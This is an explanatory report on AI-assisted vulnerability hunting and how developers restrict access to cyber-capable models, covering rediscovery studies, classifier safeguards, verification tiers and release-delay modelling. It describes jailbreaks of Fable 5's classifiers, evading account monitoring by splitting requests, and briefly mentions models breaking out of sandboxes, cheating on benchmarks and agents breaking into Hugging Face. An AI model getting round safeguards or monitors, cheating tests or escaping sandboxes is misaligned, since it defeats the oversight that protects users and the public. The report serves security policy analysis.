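In 2014, a serious flaw called Heartbleed drew attention to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Its developers then became much more active, and 91 flaws had been found and fixed by the end of 2016. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) concluded that a low count of known flaws may only mean that nobody has searched much.

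In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020, added nine years of data on Firefox, and concluded that both had become more secure. Six years later, AI models found almost 300 more flaws in Firefox. Some of these may be in code written since 2020, but the number is a reason not to treat a period with few discoveries as proof that few flaws remain.

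### How often two people find the same flaw

Other studies measured rediscovery directly. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) counted Microsoft flaws that two or more people had reported independently. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) did the same for serious flaws in four open-source products. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, used a private collection of about 200 exploits for flaws that were not publicly known when the collection's owners acquired them, and measured how many of these flaws outsiders later found and disclosed.

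| Study | Flaws | Time allowed for a second discovery | Found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products | Until the patch | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | 1,798 in Chrome | Until the patch | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | 472 in Firefox | Until the patch | 14.0% |
| Herr and colleagues | 352 in Android | Until the patch | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | 57 in OpenSSL | Until the patch | 3.5% |
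| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection | 90 days | 0.9% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection | 1 year | 5.8% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection | 14 years | 40% |

Herr and colleagues disputed the low RAND figures, but much of the difference between their figures comes from what each team counted. The private group looked for flaws it could exploit, often using different methods from people who report bugs to makers. Many of those people use similar automated tools, so they tend to find the same easy flaws. In data that Herr and colleagues obtained from Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for bug reports, searchers rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws but 28.1% of those one level down, which fits this explanation.

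Figures from bug reports also miss many rediscoveries. Attackers don't report the flaws they find, and other people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, so one that the maker fixes in a week has only that week to be reported twice. Records can miss rediscoveries even before the patch. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

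Some discoveries counted as independent may not be. Bug hunters follow each other's work, and one person's find can prompt others to search the same part of a program. This could help explain why more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original report.

None of these percentages shows what share of attackers' supply of flaws a large AI search would remove. Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws, including 5 of the 10 that attackers hold. Attackers knew about only 0.5% of the flaws defenders found, but fixing those 5 removes half of the attackers' supply. The RAND study comes closest to measuring this share, since it started from a private collection and counted how much of it outsiders uncovered. Outsiders found about 6% a year, but they worked at human speed. Defenders who find ten times as many flaws should uncover a larger share, unless they keep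 finding a kind that attackers don't use.

Ablon and Bogart point out that the overlap between the flaws different searchers find may be low because flaws are so plentiful that searchers seldom pick the same one, or because flaws are so hard to find that few people ever do. If flaws are plentiful, fixing one protects users only a little because attackers can find another. If flaws are hard to find, attackers may struggle to get around the fix, but they probably would not have found the flaw anyway.

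### Which searchers run out of flaws?

Lohn and Jackson, whose model of patching appeared in the previous section, also modelled how fast a searcher finds new flaws in one program:

$$R(t) = C\,t^{-\alpha}$$

$R(t)$ is the number of flaws found per week after $t$ weeks. $C$ sets the initial pace, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the pace falls as the easy flaws run out. Adding up the weeks from week 1 to week $T$ gives the total:

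$$S(T) = \frac{C}{1-\alpha}\left(T^{\,1-\alpha} - 1\right)$$

If $\alpha$ is above 1, the total number of flaws found approaches a ceiling of $C/(\alpha-1)$, and the searcher is left with few new ones to find. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the total keeps growing. Real programs have a finite number of flaws, so the growth must stop eventually, but Lohn and Jackson saw no sign that human searchers were near that point.

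They took their values from two kinds of search. Simple fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it crashes, have an $\alpha$ between 2 and 4. Participants in a reward programme, as a group, have an $\alpha$ of about 0.4 and a $C$ of about 6. The table applies the formula to these searchers and to two imagined AI systems. The fuzzer row uses an $\alpha$ of 3, which matches their estimate of 85.5 for $C$.

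| Searcher | $\alpha$ | Found in the first year | Found in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fuzzer | 3 | 43 | 43 |
| People in a reward programme | 0.4 | 97 | 416 |
| AI that works like those people, but ten times faster | 0.4 | 416 | About 1,690 |
| AI that starts at the human pace but is better at finding hard flaws | 0.04 | About 270 | About 2,520 |

The faster AI finds as many flaws in one year as the people find in ten. That is only about four times as many as they find in their first year, because the AI also runs out of easy flaws sooner. The AI that is better at hard flaws finds fewer than the faster AI in the first year but overtakes it later.

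Lohn and Jackson concluded that defenders who want to leave few flaws for attackers may be better off with a fast searcher than a creative one. A fast searcher with a high $\alpha$ can find nearly all the flaws it is capable of finding before the software is released. A creative searcher keeps finding flaws for years, and somebody has to install a patch for each one.

But defenders can't choose which tools attackers use to find flaws. When a fuzzer stops finding flaws in a program, that shows only that the program is safe from similar fuzzers. If attackers have a model that can find flaws fuzzers miss, defenders need one too, even if it finds more flaws than they would like to handle.

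### What Firefox shows so far

Mozilla's experience with Firefox in early 2026 is a small test of what happens when a stronger model searches code that another model has already searched. Firefox 148 fixed 22 flaws found with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox 150 fixed 271 found with an early version of Mythos Preview, according to Mozilla's announcement, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

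Firefox clearly still had many flaws after the first search. The two versions are so close together that most of the 271 flaws were probably already there when Opus 4.6 searched. A stronger model therefore seems able to find many flaws that a weaker one could not.

But the twelvefold increase is a poor measure of how much better Mythos Preview is, because Mozilla may have searched more of the code the second time or used more computing time. Two results also can't show whether new flaws will keep turning up. Mythos Preview may have a high $C$ and a high $\alpha$, in which case it would find a great many flaws and then few more, or it may have a low $\alpha$ and keep finding them. The best test would be to run the same model on the repaired code with the same effort, and then run a stronger one.

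Anthropic's open-source programme does not settle the question either, because its totals don't separate projects scanned for the first time from those scanned again.

The value of a head start also depends on how often different models find the same flaws. Anthropic expects this to become more common. OpenAI reported that its Codex Security tool independently identified the faulty code behind four of six flaws later fixed in dnsmasq, a small networking program. That is far above the older rediscovery rates, but the sample is tiny and OpenAI chose it.

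A larger comparison could also give a rough estimate of how many flaws are left. If two models each find 100 flaws in a program and 80 of them are the same, there are probably about 125 that they can find (100 × 100 ÷ 80). If only 10 are the same, the estimate is 1,000. The method assumes that the models search independently, so the estimate will be too low if both tend to find the same easy flaws.

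Even when defenders find most of the flaws that attackers could find, some remain to exploit. If defenders fix 80% of 1,000 flaws that an equal model could find, 200 remain, and an attacker may need only one. Rescorla cites Anderson's argument that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favours attackers for this reason. The fixes still help, because attackers have to search longer and may not find a flaw that suits their target.

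### Checking new code before release

Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to eventually make software far more secure, because developers will use them to catch bugs before releasing code. A flaw caught this early never reaches users, so there is no patch for them to install or for attackers to study.

How much this helps depends on how much new code developers write and how many old flaws remain. Suppose a program has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, developers add 100 a year, and searchers find and fix a fifth of the existing ones each year. The table shows what happens if a check before release catches 90% of the new flaws. All the numbers are invented.

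| Case | New flaws released each year | Left after five years | Level eventually reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 664 | 500 |
| Check | 10 | 361 | 50 |
| Check, but twice as much new code | 20 | 395 | 100 |
| Check, but ten times as much new code | 100 | 664 | 500 |

The check makes a large difference in the long run unless the amount of new code grows about as fast as the checking improves. In the first five years, the old flaws matter more. In the second case, if searchers also removed half of the existing flaws each year instead of a fifth, only about 51 would remain after five years.

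The OpenBSD data support this emphasis on old code. At least 61% of the code in the last version that Ozment and Schechter studied had not changed in 7.5 years, and 62% of the reported flaws dated from before the study began. Shi and colleagues found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than earlier developers did.

A check also finds only the flaws that the current model can detect. When a stronger model arrives, developers have to search the whole program again, including code that passed the earlier check. Early access to the stronger model gives them time to search before attackers can do the same, but only for software that somebody still maintains.

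## How developers limit access to cyber-capable models

The simplest way to keep a strong model from attackers is not to release it. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra about a month before its September 2026 release because the model had triggered the company's safety protocols. But outside defenders can't use an unreleased model, and it can still do harm. Somebody may steal it, and OpenAI was only testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July.

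Withholding a model also stops helping once another company releases an equally capable one. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those developers could release them without safeguards. Developers therefore give some people early access and limit what everyone else can do with the model.

### Chosen partners

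Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. Its 11 launch partners were large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members could use the model for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens.

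On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

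A small group is easier to check than the general public, but each member has employees, contractors and suppliers, and an outsider who takes over one of their accounts can use the model too. Restricting access to a small group also leaves out most defenders. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had about 200 members. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get an advantage over their competitors.

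Membership doesn't guarantee repairs either. Broadcom was a launch partner, but in July it declined to request a CVE number for the old Wi-Fi flaw in its router software.

### Sixty-three days to a general release

Anthropic uses the term "Mythos-class" for Mythos Preview and later models of similar or greater ability. It released the first public one, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. Glasswing members received Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

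| Date in 2026 | Developer | Change in access |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI | Starts Trusted Access for Cyber |
| 7 April | Anthropic | Gives Mythos Preview to about 50 partners |
| 14 April | OpenAI | Adds tiers, with GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest |
| 7 May | OpenAI | Starts a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| 2 June | Anthropic | Adds about 150 organisations to Glasswing |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to partners |
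| 12 June | Anthropic | Suspends both models after a US government order |
| 1 July | Anthropic | Restores Fable 5 worldwide |
| 11 August | OpenAI | Has two tiers in its Daybreak programme |
| Early September | OpenAI | Releases Astra, reserving its strongest cyber functions |
| 6 October | Anthropic | Lets individuals and more organisations apply for Mythos |
| 5 November | OpenAI | Introduces GPT-6 Cyber |
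| 9 November | Anthropic | Releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

The 63 days are only a rough measure of the head start. The public had Fable 5 for three days before Anthropic had to suspend it, and got it back on day 85. Other companies' models also affect the head start. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was close behind Mythos Preview on ExploitGym but far behind on ExploitBench.

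Fable 5's safeguards also kept the public from using the model's full hacking ability after the general release. Individuals could not apply for access to Mythos itself until 6 October, 182 days after the April announcement, and then only for defensive work. Whether these delays were long enough depends on how many machines their owners patched in the meantime, which the next section considers.

### Blocking some uses

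Fable 5 relies on classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. When a classifier detects a request related to cybersecurity, Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that is worse at hacking, answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Other classifiers detect attempts to train a rival model on Fable 5's answers, since that model could have similar abilities without the safeguards.

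Defenders and attackers make many of the same requests. A request to find a flaw, for example, may come from a programmer who wants to fix it or a criminal who wants to exploit it. Anthropic therefore uses classifiers to block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and some that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who finds a small gap in the classifiers will then usually reach only harmless tasks within that margin. At launch, the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions.

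A way around these safeguards is called a jailbreak. The most dangerous type is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks at once. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by its launch, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks preventing all jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people using them.

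A week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. It had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before launch, so they may have improved late. But Anthropic largely decided for itself that they were ready, and it had a commercial reason to release the model.

Anthropic kept this arrangement when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The two are again the same model, but everyone can use Fable, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early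 tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before, but the drop in blocks can't confirm that, because looser safeguards would also block fewer requests.

The protection the split adds depends on what attackers can do with other models. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, and the cheaper Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards off. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the bugs Mythos found were missed by every other leading model it tested, which implies that at least one of those models found each of the remaining bugs. If attackers can use those models freely, restricting Mythos mainly keeps them from finding the sixth that the other models missed.

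### The shutdown in June

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The order came after Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including some of its own, could do the same. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming more often.

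Anthropic has since proposed four questions for judging a jailbreak:

- How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to use?
- How easily can others find it?

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique added almost nothing to what was already available, and the shutdown protected very few machines. The government has not published its own assessment, but Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

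The shutdown also affected defenders. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved them on 26 June, but foreign Glasswing members waited longer. The order did not cover older models, so members could presumably still use Mythos Preview. The public had no access to Fable 5 for 19 days. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

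### Government access before release

On 2 June, ten days before the shutdown, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and security. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes the order as a voluntary framework for AI companies. The order also set up a clearinghouse for government agencies to share information on vulnerabilities.

After the shutdown, Anthropic promised to give selected agencies early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the model and its safeguards before a broad release. Anthropic also promised to assign staff to help them and to report serious jailbreaks and misuse to the government.

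Government testers may know about threats that a company doesn't, and they don't profit from a release. But the June shutdown showed that the government can also use compulsory powers. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and electronic surveillance agency, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and sometimes delays them. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but does not name them.

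Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process for doing so. The secrecy makes planning harder for defenders, who can't tell when they will get access to a model or whether they might lose it.

### Verifying users

Anthropic also grants access to Mythos through applications to its *Cyber Verification Program*. The program has had three tiers since 6 October, and existing Glasswing members are moving to the highest.

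| Tier | What it allows | Who can apply | Default limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | None | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

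Individuals have to show a passport or other official photo ID, sometimes take a live selfie, and describe the security work they do. Organisations give their registration details and confirm that they have certain protections, such as a second login step. For Red Team Access, they also have to confirm that they run background checks and give evidence of their work. A security testing firm, for example, can submit a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for Specialized Access. All tiers prohibit extortion, physical damage and mass destruction of data, among other things.

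These checks verify identity better than intent. A criminal with a clean record and a plausible job could pass the check for Defense Access, although that tier doesn't allow exploit writing. Organisations mostly vouch for their own security controls, so Anthropic may not know if one is careless. Credit for finding a flaw is weaker evidence of expertise than it used to be, because people with little skill can now find flaws using a public model.

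Stolen accounts are another risk. A thief can use a stolen password or access key (a code that lets a program use the model) only until it stops working, so Anthropic requires organisations to replace keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys and will require a login method that resists phishing. These rules should make a stolen key much less useful, but they won't stop an employee from misusing an approved account.

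### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI adopted verification earlier than Anthropic. It began Trusted Access for Cyber in February with GPT-5.3-Codex, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI added tiers that give users more powerful functions if they pass stricter checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this approach with Anthropic's narrower release. The highest tier received GPT-5.4-Cyber, which has fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in May.

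OpenAI's Daybreak programme for defenders had two tiers by 11 August (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). Daybreak Blue gives security teams OpenAI's general models for defensive work such as finding flaws, reviewing code and checking patches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Daybreak Red is for specialists who test whether an attack works. UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* reports that only "trusted customer partners" can join.

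Astra followed in September. OpenAI judged that the model had reached its "critical" threshold for cyber ability and at first limited its strongest functions to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The latest specialist model is GPT-6 Cyber, which organisations can apply to use through Daybreak. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained it to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets. Staying within those limits matters because even a well-meaning verified user can cause damage if the model attacks the wrong system.

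Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes have become more alike, but they differ technically. Anthropic's Mythos is the same model as Fable with some safeguards removed, while OpenAI trains its Cyber models specifically for security work. OpenAI's terms also bar Trusted Access customers from passing that access on to their own customers. Anthropic allows some sharing of this kind after a separate approval, for instance when a security firm's staff use Claude and give the client only a finished report.

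Google has taken part in Anthropic's system as a Glasswing launch partner, and it also sells approved customers access to Claude models through its cloud service. To use the Cyber Verification Program there, customers must accept extra safety terms and share their data with Anthropic. Google is also helping to draft the common standard for judging jailbreaks.

### Monitoring accounts

A classifier may miss an attack that a user splits into many harmless-looking requests. To look for such patterns, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who normally have stricter privacy terms. It says it doesn't train models on this data and logs every time an employee looks at it. OpenAI's verified users also accept stricter monitoring, and individuals who use its most permissive models must turn on extra account security, according to SecurityBrief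 UK.

Monitoring helps most when an attack takes a long time or the attacker keeps using the same account. Detection may come too late if the model has already written a working exploit, because closing the account doesn't delete the attacker's copy. An attacker can also spread requests across several accounts or developers, so that no single developer sees the whole pattern.

Some organisations are exempt from data retention and can use the Cyber Verification Program for internal work without Anthropic storing their requests. If someone takes over one of their accounts, Anthropic has less evidence to investigate. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data on cloud systems they control, which would protect their privacy but make the records depend partly on their security.

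### Sharing findings without sharing the model

A developer can also keep a model to itself and share only what the model finds. Since 21 August, business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. The tool returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but the customer can't give Mythos other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access. Security companies are building similar products that run Mythos in the background.

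This stops a user from asking Mythos to write an exploit, but a list of unpatched flaws is also useful to an attacker, especially when the code runs on other people's machines. Anthropic says the tool is for code that customers own, a rule that is hard to apply to open-source software because anyone can copy it. An attacker with a business account could scan a popular project and then use a different model to write the exploits. Customers don't need to join the Cyber Verification Program to use the tool, so its other account checks are very important.

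Restricting a model and restricting its findings solve different problems. Anthropic can cut off access to Mythos within hours, as it did in June, but it can't take back a description of a flaw that somebody has saved. A patch can make that description harmless on every machine that installs it, but the model can still find new flaws.

### When the fix takes years

Restricting findings matters most when there is no quick patch. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that secure internet traffic, through tests of unreleased models. The weaknesses are mathematical, so correcting a programming mistake won't remove them. The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods that rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand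 quantum computers. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public.

They told the US government about the weaknesses, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods. In July, Anthropic had instead published details of two attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one on a proposed signature method called HAWK and one on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details helped other researchers without exposing anyone.

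The December findings concern cryptography that people depend on now, and replacing it is slow because the programs at both ends of a connection must support the new method. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years to switch their own systems but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. Most organisations have fewer engineers, and many discontinued routers and old industrial controllers will probably never get the new methods. Switching also doesn't protect encrypted messages that an attacker has already recorded and may be able to read later.

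Secrecy may not last that long. Two companies separately found weaknesses, though they have not said whether they found the same ones, and VandeHei reports that Google made similar but lesser progress. The government asked the companies to pause this research, partly because officials feared that China could steal it, but it's unclear whether all of them did. The joint statement justifies the research as a way to give defenders time, and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

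A pause would leave fewer findings to steal, but defenders would also know less about which systems to replace first. The companies and the government have settled on a partial warning, telling everyone to move to the new methods without explaining how to attack the old ones. Organisations can act on this warning because the replacement standards already exist.

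## How long a model should be held back

Each month of delay gives owners more time to repair their machines, but it also keeps the model from defenders outside the early-access group. Whether another month is worthwhile depends on how many machines owners will repair in that time and whether attackers will still lack an equally capable model at the end of it.

### What each added month buys

The table shows the share of machines still vulnerable at the end of delays of different lengths, using the earlier example in which owners fix 70% of machines quickly, 20% slowly and 10% never. It covers three cases: defenders find a flaw and write the patch on the first day, they find it on the first day but need 60 days to write the patch, or they find and patch flaws at an even pace throughout the delay. The figure for the third case is an average over all the flaws.

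| Length of delay | Patch on day 0 | Patch on day 60 | Flaws found at an even pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 68% | 100% | 83% |
| 60 days | 50% | 100% | 70% |
| 90 days | 39% | 68% | 62% |
| 120 days | 33% | 50% | 55% |
| 180 days | 26% | 33% | 47% |
| 360 days | 20% | 22% | 35% |

When a patch is available on day 0, owners repair 32% of the machines in the first month, 18% in the second and less than 3% in the sixth. After that, they repair about 1% more each month.

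A slow patch changes which months of delay matter. If the patch takes 60 days, holding the model back for those 60 days protects nobody, and the third month of delay is the most useful. Many open-source flaws take at least this long to patch. Half of those Anthropic reported probably went more than five months without a patch.

A real search is closest to one that finds flaws at an even pace, because defenders keep finding them until the last day of the delay. At that pace, 47% of machines are still vulnerable to the average flaw after 180 days, compared with 26% if defenders had found every flaw at the start. Searching hard in the first weeks therefore leaves fewer machines vulnerable than spreading the same work over the whole delay.

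Holding a model back postpones attacks on discontinued routers and other systems with flaws that never get a patch. That has some value, but the systems are just as vulnerable when the delay ends.

### How soon others catch up

Open-weight models limit how long a delay can be useful, because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor or withdraw them.

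The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the estimate on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the network simulations weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. The US testing centre CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits.

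AISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models from before April 2026. That month, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought one of the largest jumps in capability AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon an open-weight model would repeat that jump.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had not repeated it in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that on ExploitBench, the test with 41 Chrome flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own, while the most capable models did so on 20 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it a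 way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer to Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own tests put it close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights (the model's parameters) for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If the weights came out on schedule, the release came about 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

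Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about a free competitor, and other tests are less clear. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from the research group Epoch AI to place GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Six to seven months before August is January or February, which predates Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 may still fall short of Mythos Preview on a broad measure. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that the testing company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks but also broke instructions. Cheating can inflate a benchmark score, but a model's tendency to break rules would not deter a criminal from using it.

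GLM-5.3 can exploit slow patching. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. With about $1,000 of computing, it built a web page that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened the page in Firefox. It did this for six recent releases of the browser. Holding back a stronger model therefore no longer prevents this kind of attack.

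In the worked example with a patch on day 0, 33% of machines are still vulnerable after a lag of four months and 25% after seven months. The uncertainty about the lag therefore matters less than how quickly patches appear.

The open-weight lag is also a poor estimate of when a particular attacker will get an equally capable model. A government or a rich criminal group may get one sooner, by stealing it, buying access through an intermediary, or training a copy on a closed model's answers. Poorer attackers may need longer, because a model they can download may still be too large for them to run. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3.

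### The Oracle's Gambit

Two papers from 2026 try to calculate when a delay is worthwhile. *The Oracle's Gambit*, by Landolt and colleagues, describes a game with three players: an AI developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer chooses how many weeks to give a new model to the defender alone. The defender and the attacker then race over one to three flaws for up to 48 weeks.

The defender has to find a flaw, build a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit. Once a patch ships, the attacker can also build an exploit from the patch and skip the search. Each player attempts one step a week, and an attempt succeeds with a probability $\kappa$ that depends on the player's AI model. A step therefore takes $1/\kappa$ weeks on average. Using Landolt and colleagues' estimates of $\kappa$ gives these average times for a single flaw:

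| Task | With Opus 4.6 | With Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker finds a flaw and builds an exploit | 11.7 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Attacker builds an exploit from a shipped patch | 5.9 weeks | 3.4 weeks |
| Defender finds, patches, tests and ships | 13.2 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

The attacker finishes about three weeks before the defender if both have Mythos Preview, and a week and a half before if both have only Opus 4.6. The defender finishes first only if it has Mythos Preview and the attacker does not. This explains the paper's main result, that the defender benefits from having a better model than the attacker, while giving both a better model does little good.

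Owners then install the patch gradually. The share of protected machines after $k$ weeks is

$$\text{protected}(k) = \min(1,\ \rho k)$$

where $\rho$ is 0.11, so every machine has the patch after about nine weeks. An attacker who starts from the patch and uses Mythos Preview has an exploit after 3.4 weeks on average, when 38% of machines are protected. With Opus 4.6 it takes 5.9 weeks, and by then 65% are protected. Withholding the new model therefore helps even after the patch is public. Attackers stop using this route when installation is fast enough to cover all machines in about 16 days.

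The developer chooses the delay $W$, in weeks, that gives the highest value of

$$U(W) = u(W) - c\,W$$

where $u(W)$ is the defender's result, mainly the damage from attacks counted as a negative number, and $c$ is the cost of each week of delay. The cost covers what the developer loses by not selling the model. A week of attacks on a fully unprotected population does one unit of damage, and $c$ is 0.05 units.

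For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best delay before public release is 12 weeks if there is one flaw and 24 weeks if there are two. Compared with immediate public release, the 24-week delay improves the defender's result by 3.48 units, carries a penalty of 1.2, and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Withholding the model from everyone works less well than giving defenders a head start, because it leaves both sides with the old model.

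The 168-day delay should not guide a real release. Landolt and colleagues had no data on the losses from delaying a release, so they tried a range of values and picked one at which the best delay is neither zero nor the maximum. A higher value would give a shorter delay. The best delay also doubles when a second flaw is added, partly because the defender can work on only one step a week. Real defenders work on thousands of flaws in parallel, so the result can't simply be scaled up.

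The attacker is also assumed to have no other source of models and to keep Opus 4.6 until the developer's delay ends. But a 168-day delay from 7 April would have lasted until 22 September, more than three weeks after the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights. Other assumptions make the defender look too strong, namely that it can see exactly how far the attacker has got and that every machine eventually gets the patch.

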